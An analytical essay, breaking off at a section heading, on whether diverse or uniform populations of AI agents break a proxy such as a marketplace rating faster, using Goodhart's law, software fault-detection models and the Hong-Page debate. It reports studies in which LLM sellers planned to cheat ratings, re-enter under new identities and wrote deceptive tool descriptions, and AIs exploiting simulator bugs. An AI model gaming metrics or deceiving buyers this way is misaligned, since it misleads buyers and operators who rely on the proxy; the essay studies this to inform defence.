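# Do diverse or uniform populations of agents break a proxy faster?

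## Proxies, loopholes and populations of searchers

A proxy is a measure that someone rewards in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Schools reward test scores in place of learning, and video sites reward hours watched in place of satisfied viewers. Anyone who gains from a high score has a reason to look for loopholes, which are ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. If enough people find and use them, the proxy breaks, meaning that a high score is no longer good evidence of progress toward the goal. Companies now deploy AI agents in large numbers, often as many copies of one model, so it matters whether diverse or uniform populations break a proxy faster.

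### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

Economists call the general tendency Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries looked for monetary measures that had a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

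The central banks' targets failed without anyone having to cheat. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can destroy the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. In the regressional form, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In the extremal form, extreme scores may lie in a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention may cut the causal path that made the proxy informative. In the adversarial form, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse.

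They divide the adversarial form by where the agent's motive comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own aims from the start and acts knowing that the regulator will select on the metric. In their toy model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else moves the metric. The agent selects for M_A = G_A · X, its own goal multiplied by the same X. If X is as often negative as positive, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated across all possible states. Among the states that pass the regulator's cutoff, however, X tends to be large, so G_A and M_A rise together and the regulator's selection ends up serving the agent.

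In a cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent its motive for raising the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Formally, the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's metric, and the agent then raises the metric in a way the regulator had not anticipated.

As recently as 2022, the adversarial form was mostly a forecast for AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes hard against a learned proxy for quality. The researchers did not expect their results to capture the adversarial form, because their models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy. They warned that their scaling laws might fail once models were.

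### A marketplace that ranks AI sellers

In a marketplace where AI agents sell services to other AI agents, the operator might list sellers by rating to send buyers to good ones. The rating is then a proxy for seller quality, and because a high rating brings orders, the listing creates the conditions for a cobra effect. Ratings matter more here than in human markets because human buyers can also rely on brands or the courts. Autonomous agents cannot use these efficiently, according to *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for a manipulation-resistant rating system.

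Something close to this marketplace already exists. ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets anyone register an AI agent on a public blockchain, where its clients can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the protocol's records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 pieces of feedback. They flagged 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of the reviewers on the three chains as coordinated fake accounts. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent on Base to about five cents on Ethereum.

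*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which GPT-4o plays every seller and buyer. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. Sellers earned $4 for an honest sale of a high-quality item and $1 for a low-quality one, but $6 for a low-quality item passed off as high-quality. Nobody told them to cheat. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted, all of them planned to cheat at the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. In 63.4% of cases they planned to re-enter the market under a new identity, and in 43.4% to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings had appeared. They planned to use two other loopholes, which the researchers call value imbalance and reputation lag, in 23.2% and 16.2% of cases. These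 figures come from five runs and measure stated intentions, which the questions themselves may have prompted, though the researchers also saw sellers re-enter the market and list counterfeits.

### Diverse and uniform populations

The miss probability is the chance that a single search by a given searcher fails to find a given loophole. A population is uniform if, for every loophole, all its members have the same miss probability, and diverse otherwise. The definition does not depend on who made the searchers or what they are called.

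Lei and colleagues' sellers come close to a uniform population, since all of them ran on GPT-4o. Some still planned to re-enter under a new name while others did not, because searchers with equal chances can get different results. In a uniform population, every searcher has the same chance of finding a given loophole, but that chance can vary from one loophole to another, as it did in that market, where the rates ranged from 16% to 100%.

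A model's name is a poor guide to its chances of finding a given loophole. In *Toolflation* (2026), Tang, Bai and colleagues set up markets of ten real data-collection tools each, in which AI sellers rewrote their tools' descriptions and AI buyers chose from the descriptions alone. Sellers built on five models from five companies all got the same one-sentence instruction to get selected more often. Sellers on one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ended with 4.7 claims per description on Amazon, and 3.3 on Instagram, that their own evidence contradicted. For each of the other four models, the figure was at most 0.8. If how often a model uses this loophole reflects its chances of finding it, those four are more like one another than like Gemini, and a marketplace that drew its sellers from them would be less diverse than the list of companies suggests. Two copies of one model can also form a diverse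 population if different instructions, tools or information give them quite different chances.

Uniformity in this sense resembles algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, but here the agents searching for loopholes are alike, not the decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one candidate, using either a private ranking or a shared, more accurate algorithmic one. It shows that both firms can rationally choose the algorithm and still hire worse people on average than if both had used private rankings. Computer security researchers raised a similar concern earlier, borrowing the metaphor from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a field planted with a single crop.

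In the marketplace, their monoculture would be a set of buyers who all consult the same rating. A uniform population of searchers is a set of sellers who, for each loophole, all have the same chance of finding it. The simplest case is a set of copies of one model with the same instructions, tools and information, where the exploiters share an algorithm. Uniform evaluators and uniform searchers can occur together or separately. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) discusses gaming in terms of the evaluators: if one algorithm judges everyone, there is one big target, although a candidate facing many algorithms may still do best to pick one firm and game its algorithm. Studying populations of searchers means holding the target fixed and varying the people and machines aiming at it.

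### Four meanings of "break"

A hypothetical marketplace has a hundred sellers and two loopholes, fake reviews and re-entry under a new name. In a uniform population, each seller has a 10% chance per week of discovering fake reviews and no chance of discovering re-entry. In a diverse population, ten sellers each have a 50% chance per week of discovering each loophole, and the other ninety never discover either. Sellers don't copy each other in either market. The expected number of finds in the first week is ten in both.

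The first discovery of a loophole by any searcher comes at almost the same time in both markets. In each market, the chance that no one finds one in the first week is under one in 30,000.

Coverage is the share of all loopholes that the population has found. After a week, the diverse sellers have almost certainly found both loopholes. The uniform sellers have found one and will never find the other, because none of the hundred can see it.

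The comparison reverses for mass use. If the threshold is half the sellers exploiting the rating, the uniform population is expected to pass it in the seventh week, while the diverse one never gets beyond a tenth. For some proxies, such a threshold matters most. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that behaves well until its agents together push it past a critical point that none could reach alone, after which further gains on the metric harm the goal. He also notes that his earlier paper with Garrabrant left the dynamics of several differing agents for others to explore.

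The operator ultimately cares how well buyers can still judge the goal from the proxy, and none of the three counts above measures that directly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) offer a way to measure it. They treat the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy and keep only the cases in which the metric exceeds a cutoff. As they raise the cutoff, they examine the correlation between goal and metric among the remaining cases, and the average value of the goal. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the correlation falls towards zero while the average goal keeps rising, which they call benign. If the two are also independent and the goal has twice the discrepancy's variance, the average goal among the remaining cases approaches two thirds of the cutoff. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum as the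 metric rises, which happens in their example with an exponentially distributed goal and a discrepancy prone to extreme values. They leave out adversarial players, so their results can be used to measure the loss but not to predict how much sellers will cause.

In Tang and colleagues' markets, widespread gaming of the proxy did not always make it uninformative. The proxy there is a tool's description rather than a rating, but buyers depend on it in the same way. Sellers on all five models inflated their descriptions. With four of the models, buyers kept choosing tools that could do the job, and their success rate held. With the fifth, sellers copied one another's wording until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. Buyers then relied on a tool's position in the list, and on Amazon their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random.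 ERC-8004 has lost information in a different way. After Xiong and colleagues discarded the feedback from flagged accounts, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left.

People who disagree about which population breaks a proxy faster are often answering different questions, so their claims could all be true of the same marketplace at the same time. The claim that diverse agents find loopholes sooner is about how quickly the first loophole is found and how many are found overall. People who fear uniform agents usually worry that many of them will use the same loophole. A third argument, that gaming may do little harm if everyone games equally because the ranking can stay the same, is about how much information the proxy still carries.

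### Software faults as a stand-in

Hardly anyone counts loopholes in metrics, so most of the relevant measurements come from searches for software faults. The literature on gamed metrics consists largely of cases. Thomas and Uminsky, for instance, describe English hospitals that met a waiting-time target by keeping patients queuing in ambulances and by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. According to official figures, 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Such cases show that people found loopholes, but they don't show how many loopholes the target had or how many searchers missed each one. With software, researchers can plant faults in a program and see who finds them.

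Loopholes resemble faults in several respects. Both sit unnoticed in a design until someone finds them, and a loophole may be far from obvious. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* reports that fake negative reviews on Apple's App Store push the targeted apps up the rankings, because the extra visibility outweighs the bad opinion. In both settings, searchers make repeated attempts, each of which may fail. Operators can also repair loopholes once they are found. Xiong and colleagues reported the weaknesses of ERC-8004 to its proposers and suggested design changes, as a security researcher would. Some cases are both loopholes and faults. Manheim cites AI systems that scored well by exploiting bugs in a physics simulator, and one that deleted the file containing the target output.

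Loopholes are harder to count than program crashes, because whether a seller has used one can be a matter of opinion. Tang and colleagues needed two counts to deal with this. One covers claims that contradict the evidence the seller was shown, which they treat as a measure of honesty. The other measures accuracy, and covers claims to supply data that the tool fails to return for most targets, whatever the seller was shown. A seller can be honest by the first count and wrong by the second, and it is not clear that such a seller has exploited anything. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Some of these sellers may have been exploiting their reputations, and others merely losing interest.

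Finding a flaw is also different from profiting from it. A bug report describes a fault and normally goes to the people who can repair it, who may pay for the report. An exploit has to work repeatedly on the live system and earn more than it costs, and its seller gains by keeping it secret. Data on software faults therefore provide much information about first discovery and coverage but almost none about mass use, because a list of reports doesn't distinguish a fault that a thousand people could have exploited from one that only its finder could have used.

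## The case that diverse searchers find more loopholes

A person who rechecks their own arithmetic is likely to repeat the first mistake, while a colleague will probably make different ones. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, turned this intuition into a model with exact conditions for when it holds. Their model describes methods of finding faults in a program, such as reading the code or running it on test cases. The same mathematics applies if the methods are searchers and the faults are loopholes in a proxy.

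The model grew out of a disappointing result about safety-critical software. Builders sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions won't fail together, but experiments published in 1986 and 1991 found that they tended to. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), calls the assumption of independent failures untenable. Some situations are hard for every team. Landing an aircraft in turbulent wind shear, for example, is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one team's program fails in some situation, that situation was probably hard, so another team's program is more likely to fail there too.

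### The miss-probability model

Suppose a program may contain any of a list of faults, some more likely to be present than others. Method A misses fault i with probability a(i), and method B misses it with probability b(i). Let E[a] be the average of a(i) over all faults, weighted by how likely each fault is to be present. E[a] is then the share of faults that one use of A leaves behind on average.

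The model assumes that, for any particular fault, separate searches succeed or fail independently. Two uses of A therefore both miss fault i with probability a(i)², and together they leave a share E[a²] of the faults. Someone who thought of the two uses as independent for a typical fault would predict (E[a])². The true share is larger by the variance of the miss probabilities:

E[a²] = (E[a])² + Var(a)

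The variance is zero only if A has the same probability of missing each fault, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that any real method is like that. Suppose A misses half the faults with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. One use leaves 50% of the faults. If repeated uses were independent, 25% would remain after two uses and 3% after five, but in fact 41% and 30% remain. The first use mostly removes the faults that A finds easily, so the faults left for later uses are harder for it to find.

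With two different methods, the covariance replaces the variance:

E[ab] = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults, and negative if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When one method is repeated, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so repetition never does better than independence predicts, while two methods with negative covariance do.

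The same formulas hold if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. This can change how a method is judged, since one that finds many trivial faults may hardly improve reliability. For a marketplace rating, the corresponding weight would be how far a loophole lets a seller's rating depart from the seller's quality. A population could then have high coverage and still miss the loopholes that matter most.

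### When one search of each beats two of either

Negative covariance shows that a pair beats the independence prediction, which is not yet a reason to prefer the pair to two uses of the better method. Littlewood and colleagues prove that one use of each is better under the following condition, which says that two uses of A leave the same share of faults as two uses of B:

E[a²] = E[b²]

The proof takes one line. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares:

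E[ab] ≤ √(E[a²] · E[b²])

Under the condition, the two averages on the right are equal, so the square root is simply E[a²], and one use of each leaves no more faults than two uses of either. The two sides are equal only if A and B have the same miss probability for every fault, that is, if they form a uniform population. Any difference between them makes the mix strictly better. Expanding E[(a − b)²] also gives the size of the advantage:

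E[ab] = E[a²] − ½ E[(a − b)²]

The term E[(a − b)²] is the measure of diversity that they propose, so the gain from mixing is exactly half the diversity.

This condition is stronger than requiring the two methods to be equally good on a single use. Suppose there are two equally likely faults, which A misses with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and B with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Each method leaves half the faults when used alone. Two uses of A leave 26%, two of B leave 41%, and one of each leaves 29%, so the uniform pair of As finds more faults than the mixed pair. The fault that is harder for A is even harder for B, so bringing in B doesn't help with it. People who call two AI models equally capable usually mean that they score alike on single attempts, which is not enough for the theorem to apply.

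Even without the condition, the inequality means that using each method once never does worse than using the worse method twice. So someone who doesn't know which of two searchers is better can guard against choosing the worse one by using both. With more than two methods, if swapping one for another makes no difference to the result, the best plan spreads the effort as evenly as possible. For example, five uses of three methods are better split two, two and one than three, one and one. A "use" can be any fixed amount of effort. If it is five searches, the same proof shows that five searches by A and five by B beat ten by either, provided ten by A miss as much as ten by B.

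### Data from railway signalling

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment on railway signalling programs. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code and half to test programs by running them. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each student worked on two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The faults were taken from those found in fieldwork at real contractors, and either method could in principle find all of them.

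The share of checkers who missed a fault is an estimate of the probability that checking will miss it, and the same goes for testing. The model uses these shares to calculate the percentage of faults that different combinations would leave undetected.

| Faults left undetected | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One test | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
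| Two tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One check and one test | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In Program 2, checkers and testers tended to miss different faults. The miss rate for one fault was 15% among checkers and 94% among testers. For another, it was 81% among checkers and 28% among testers. Across faults, the covariance between the two groups' miss rates is −0.038. If one checker has missed a fault, the chance that a second checker also misses it rises from 44% to 58%, while the chance that a tester misses it falls from 49% to 41%.

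The covariance in Program 1 is slightly positive (0.004), and the mix still beats two checks, though by a smaller margin. Neither program satisfies the theorem's condition, because in both programs two checks leave fewer faults than two tests. The condition guarantees that mixing wins, but mixing can win without it.

These percentages for pairs are calculated from the results of people who worked alone. Squaring a proportion estimated from about thirty people slightly overstates the true square, which biases the comparison against repetition. Here the error is less than one percentage point, too small to explain the mix's lead. A more serious limit is that checking and testing are different activities, for which the students had different training. Two AI models given the same task may differ much less, and the overlap between human and AI searchers would need to be measured.

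The data also provide an example in which mixing appears to lose despite negative covariance. Four of the sixteen faults involved labels for a train's route over particular track sections. On average, 70% of checkers missed such a fault, against 29% of testers. For the other twelve, the figures were 33% and 55%. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that in a new program with equal numbers of each kind of fault, two tests would leave 19.2% of the faults, and one test plus one check would leave 19.4%. This proves that negative covariance doesn't guarantee that mixing wins, but the example is unreliable. It treats all faults of one kind as equally hard, which makes repetition look better than it is. The same shortcut on the original sixteen faults gave 24.5% for two tests, while calculating fault by fault gave 30.6%. An error of that size would easily erase the 0.2-point lead of two tests over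 the mix.

### Four loopholes and ten searches

The same arithmetic applies to a proxy with four loopholes. In each search, a type A searcher independently finds each of the first two loopholes with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. For a type B searcher, these probabilities are reversed.

Five searches by A find an average of 2.39 of the four loopholes. Five more by A raise the average only to 2.80, because nearly all the loopholes they find are ones A has already found. If B does the second five searches instead, the average rises to 3.90.

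Diverse and uniform populations take the same time, on average, to find their first loophole. Any single search, by A or by B, has a 77% chance of finding at least one loophole, so the first find takes 1.3 searches on average. More generally, when finds are independent, the chance that a series of searches finds nothing is the product of each search's chance of finding nothing, whether or not the searchers are alike. A diverse population can therefore be much better at covering the loopholes without finding the first one any sooner.

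The result changes if loopholes are scarce. Suppose the proxy has only one loophole, equally likely to be any of the four. A population of As needs 11 searches on average to find it, because two of the four take about 2 searches and the other two take about 20. If each search is equally likely to come from A or B, the average is 3.6. So diverse searchers find the first loophole sooner when the proxy is hard to game, but this claim is wrong, or at least unsupported, when the proxy has several loopholes.

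Mixing in a poor searcher can also reduce coverage. If B has only a 0.02 chance of finding each of the four loopholes, five searches by each find 2.54 on average, fewer than the 2.80 that A finds alone in ten. The first find also takes longer, 2.3 searches on average if each search is equally likely to come from either type. But B can be much worse than A and still be worth including. If B's chance is about 0.057 on every loophole, the mix finds as many as A alone, although A's average chance is 0.275, nearly five times as high. A's repeated searches add so little that even a weak searcher makes up for the searches it replaces, provided it has some chance of finding the loopholes A is unlikely to find.

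The example can also make uniformity look worse than it is. Suppose a third type, C, has a 0.275 chance of finding each of the four loopholes. On average, one search by C finds as many loopholes as one by A, and ten searches by C find 3.84, almost as many as ten by the mix of A and B. The population of As does worse because every A is weak on the same two loopholes. A uniform population without such weak spots finds almost as many loopholes as a diverse one. The gap between A alone and the mix also closes with many more than ten searches.

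### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known formal argument for diversity is also the most disputed. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model a problem solver as a rule for moving from one candidate solution to a better one. A solver gets stuck when its rule leads to nothing better, but a solver with a different rule may be able to go on from there. If the solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, the group gets stuck only at a solution that no member can improve.

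In Hong and Page's simulation, solutions are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver consists of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, which it tries in order, moving whenever the new point has a higher value. Hong and Page ranked all possible solvers by how well they did alone, then compared the ten best with ten picked at random. With steps of up to 12, the random ten reached an average value of 94.53 and the best ten 92.56. With steps of up to 20, which allows 6,840 different solvers, the random ten averaged 96.08 and the best ten 93.52. The gap was smaller for groups of twenty with steps of up to 12, where the random group averaged 94.72 and the best group 93.78. The best solvers were also more alike. With steps of up to 20, two of them had different step lengths in 74% of positions on average, compared with 94% for the random group.

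The theorem that accompanies the simulation assumes that no solver ever moves to a worse solution, that every solver sometimes fails to reach the best one, that wherever one solver gets stuck short of it at least one other can move on, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Hong and Page show that if a very large number of solvers are drawn at random from such a set, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals in the draw. The random group will almost surely include, for each sticking point, a solver that can get past it, and so will always reach the best solution. The group of the best individuals will consist entirely of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. Hong and Page add that the copies appear only in the simple, finite version of the theorem, and that in the general version the best solvers become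 similar without being identical.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, objected to almost every part of Hong and Page's argument. Her first objection is that they misread their own assumption about sticking points. It guarantees only that some solver moves, but they treat it as guaranteeing that some solver improves. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them forever. She gives an example with four solutions and three solvers that satisfies all the assumptions, but in which no group beats the best solver alone. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have equal values repairs the theorem.

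Thompson's main complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. It assumes that one group always succeeds and compares it with copies of a solver that it assumes sometimes fails. She also points out that the number of solvers drawn generally has to be much larger than the number of different solvers. Her example has six different solvers and compares fifty drawn at random with the best fifty out of 10,000, which are all copies of one solver. Page had applied the theorem to choosing two hundred employees from thousands of applicants, but an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant. The simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, and she attributes its result to randomness, which is well known to improve many algorithms. When she repeated the simulation and picked groups of ten to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, each did worse than the median of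 200 random groups.

The replies have defended the theorem more successfully than its application. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a note on Thompson's challenge, finds considerable value in her discussion of randomization but calls her criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant to the validity of the theorem". That is too harsh on her counterexample, which refutes the theorem as Hong and Page first stated it, though the theorem is easy to repair. Daniel Singer disagrees with her about randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, agrees with Thompson that the theorem follows trivially from its premises and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity.

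*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication of the simulation, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* offers part of an answer: random groups tend to be more diverse than groups of experts if the landscape of solutions is rugged enough and there are many possible search rules. Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a more modest lesson in comments for a conference. A coach picks the fastest runners for a relay team, but he takes Hong and Page to show that it isn't true by definition that the best team always consists of the best individuals, because there is at least one way of modeling group problem solving in which it doesn't.

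Thompson's complaint about clones loses much of its force when the solvers are AI agents. A company can run fifty copies of its best model, so the comparison that sounded absurd for job applicants is the one that matters here. But the assumption that copies are useless doesn't carry over. Hong and Page's solvers are deterministic, so a second copy starting where the first stopped stays there. In the miss-probability model from software testing, such a solver's chance of missing from any given starting point is either 0 or 1. Adding a second copy squares that probability, which leaves it unchanged. Language models normally sample their outputs, so a second copy may succeed where the first failed. Hong and Page's model is the extreme case of the software-testing model, so it overstates the disadvantage of a uniform population.

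*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) avoids the clones with a simpler model. There are twenty skills, and a problem is harder when fewer of them work on it. Suppose two people have two skills each, and each skill that works on the problem gives its holder a 0.5 chance of making progress. If only one of the twenty skills works, a pair with four different skills makes progress 10% of the time, and a pair with the same two skills 7.5%. If all twenty work, both pairs make progress 94% of the time. Diversity can even make up for lower ability on the hard problem. With a chance of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the pair with different skills makes progress 8% of the time, still more than the stronger but identical pair, though on the easiest problem it falls to 87%.

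This agrees with the four-loophole example, where A and B tied for first discovery when several loopholes were open but the mix was much faster when only one was. Geller and Misiurewicz also apply the model to defenders, who have to stop every line of attack. Suppose there are twenty kinds of attack and each of two defenders can stop ten of them, each with probability 0.7. If an attacker uses two kinds at once, defenders with different specialties stop both 49% of the time, while defenders with the same specialties stop both only 20% of the time. The people who look after a proxy may therefore need diversity more than those who attack it.

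### Communities of different AI models

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) makes the most direct recent argument for mixing AI models. It argues that groups of models that work differently are more likely to produce scientific breakthroughs than the single models AI developers have aimed to build, rank and sell. The paper is about discovery rather than gaming, but if it is right, the same groups should also be good at finding loopholes, since a model that looks for unconventional ways to solve a problem can also look for unconventional ways to raise a score.

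Singer and Garzino Demo expect three benefits from diversity. Different searchers explore more of the possible solutions, are less likely to settle too early on a misleading one, and can divide careful and speculative work among themselves. They illustrate settling too early with research on peptic ulcers. A mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, most researchers accepted stomach acid as the cause, and only a few kept pursuing the bacterial hypothesis until decisive evidence arrived in the 1980s. In human groups, this variety also causes disagreement and slows coordination. Singer and Garzino Demo expect AI groups to avoid most of these problems, since models trained differently don't resent one another and computers can pursue many approaches in parallel.

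The support for each benefit is uneven. The argument for breadth relies on Hong and Page's theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on hard enough problems, but the theorem is too disputed to support so strong a claim. The miss-probability model would support the argument better, because it doesn't assume that the group always succeeds, and it shows how much diversity is worth and when ability outweighs it. The historical cases, which also include CRISPR and the structure of DNA, are all successes. They show that varied communities have made great discoveries, but without a comparable set of uniform communities, they can't show that variety made the difference.

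There is evidence from simulation for early settling. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) models a hundred researchers, each with twenty yes-or-no choices whose values depend on one another. Researchers improve their choices by changing one, copying a better-performing neighbor or asking an AI. One version of the AI passes on part of the solution of one of the ten best performers, whoever is asking. A community using this version did well at first but ended up with worse solutions in the long run, and its members became alike faster than those of a community without AI. An AI that tailored its advice to each researcher worked best when researchers used it rarely. When they used it often, the community did best if only half of them had access.

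*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review that also covers Hong and Page's model, argues that groups generally do better if their members stay different for a while. Applied to loopholes, this would mean that sellers who all take advice from one model crowd into the first exploit that works and stop looking for others. The simulation builds in this crowding, because its shared AI repeats what already works for someone. Copies of a model that search without learning each other's results don't have this reason to converge early, although they may still have the same weak spots.

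Singer and Garzino Demo suggest three ways to make AI searchers different. The easiest is to raise the randomness with which copies of one model choose their words, so that they produce less likely outputs. The next is to give the copies different instructions, such as asking one to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Training models on different data or giving them different architectures creates the deepest differences. Singer and Garzino Demo don't count "mixture of experts" models or self-criticism as diversity. A mixture of experts model sends each query to a few of its internal parts, but those parts were trained together toward one objective, so they tend to have the same blind spots. A model told to criticize its own answer draws on the same training that produced the answer, so it will usually miss the same errors.

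This last point is in tension with their claim that copies under different instructions can provide the benefits of diversity. If a model prompted as a critic can't escape the gaps in its training, the same model prompted as an economist can't either. One way to reconcile the two claims is to consider the probability that the model misses each loophole. Different instructions can change the model's chance of finding a loophole that it already has some chance of finding, so a population with several sets of instructions would find more of these than a population with one set. But if the model misses a loophole whatever its instructions, only a different model, tool or source of information can help. The more loopholes there are of this second kind, the more a marketplace's operator should worry about variety in the underlying models rather than in their prompts.

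Most of these arguments also assume cooperation. Hong and Page's solvers hand their progress to the next in line, and Singer and Garzino Demo's communities debate, divide up tasks or publish results. Sellers who game a rating are rivals, and one who finds a profitable loophole has good reason to keep it secret. This secrecy doesn't reduce coverage in the miss-probability model, which counts a loophole as found if anyone has found it, but it does prevent searchers from building on each other's partial successes. If an exploit takes two steps, and only seller A is likely to find one and only seller B the other, it may stay undiscovered in a diverse marketplace unless sellers can watch each other, as they did in Tang and colleagues' markets when they copied one another's wording.

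## The case that copies of one model act together

A human seller who works out how to get convincing fake reviews may keep the method secret, so rivals need time to learn it. Meanwhile, the operator may notice the trick and repair the rating. If the sellers are copies of one model with the same tools, all of them can do whatever one of them can do. Copies also tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so the delay between first discovery and mass use could disappear.

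This argument combines two claims. The first, that one copy's exploit works for every other copy, is hard to dispute as long as the copies have the same tools and the operator treats them alike. The second, that they will all use it at once, is much stronger, and uniformity alone doesn't support it. A hundred fair coins have the same chance of landing heads, but they rarely all do, because the tosses are independent. Copies likewise act together only if their results are correlated.

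### A hundred agents with a 10% chance each

Suppose each of 100 sellers has a 10% chance of exploiting a rating this month. The expected number of exploiters is ten, whether or not the sellers' behavior is linked. If they act independently, the actual number will probably be close to ten. If they are perfectly correlated, either all of them exploit the rating or none does. In an intermediate case, there is a 20% chance that something makes all the sellers act alike and an 80% chance that they act independently, so the correlation between any two sellers is 0.2.

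| | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of exploiters | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least 5 | 97.6% | 80.1% | 10% |
| Chance of at least 30 | about 1 in 40 million | 2% | 10% |

Correlation makes it less likely that a few sellers exploit the rating and more likely that many do. If five sellers with fake reviews are enough to make buyers distrust the rating, the operator is better off with correlated sellers, who probably won't exploit the rating. If it takes thirty, independent sellers pose almost no risk, but even a weak correlation makes the risk real. The 2% could change if the same correlation arose in a different way.

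A 10% chance of exploiting the rating can also mean either that the model does so at random in one run out of ten, or that it has a 10% chance of having a fixed habit of always doing so and otherwise never does. An operator who tests the first kind of model twenty times has an 88% chance of seeing at least one exploit. For the second kind, one test shows how every copy will behave, so perfectly correlated sellers are easier to vet than independent ones. But this advantage disappears if the habit appears only in situations the test left out. Then all hundred copies pass the test and exploit the rating once they meet such a situation in the market.

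Real copies fall somewhere between these cases. Their outputs differ because they are sampled randomly, but the copies still tend to act alike because they share the same training, instructions and news. Uncertainty about how hard a loophole is for the model also creates correlation, as in the miss-probability model.

### How long it takes to reach a threshold

The same comparison can be made over time. Suppose each agent finds a certain loophole at a constant rate r, so that it takes 1/r on average, and starts using it immediately. In a large population of independent agents, the share that has found the loophole by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). The population therefore reaches a share f at

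t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / r

Perfectly correlated copies all find the loophole at the same moment, after 1/r on average, whatever share of agents is needed to break the proxy. Independent agents take the same time when ln(1/(1 − f)) = 1, so f = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The copies are therefore faster on average only if breaking the proxy takes a larger share than that. If r is 1% per day, independent agents reach a 5% share in about 5 days and a 90% share in about 230, while the copies take 100 days on average in both cases.

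The copies' arrival time can vary a lot around its average. The chance that they arrive before independent agents reach a share f is f, so with a threshold of 5% the copies get there first 5% of the time. Above a threshold of 50%, they are more likely than not to get there first, but their average time stays longer until the threshold reaches 63%, because they sometimes take very long. An operator who has to prepare for the worst case may care more about the 5% chance that all hundred sellers start exploiting within five days than about the average.

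Uniform agents can also be faster without acting together. Suppose half the sellers find the loophole at a rate of 1.9% per day and the other half at 0.1%, for an average of 1%. They make their first discovery as soon as sellers who all search independently at 1%, but they take 116 days to reach half the population, compared with 69 for the uniform sellers. The fast half finds the loophole early, and reaching the threshold then depends on the slow half. More generally, if agents search independently for one loophole and don't copy each other, unequal rates with the same average always delay mass use. This is a better argument than perfect correlation that uniform populations are dangerous at moderate thresholds, because it doesn't require the copies to act at the same moment.

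### Copies that pool what they find

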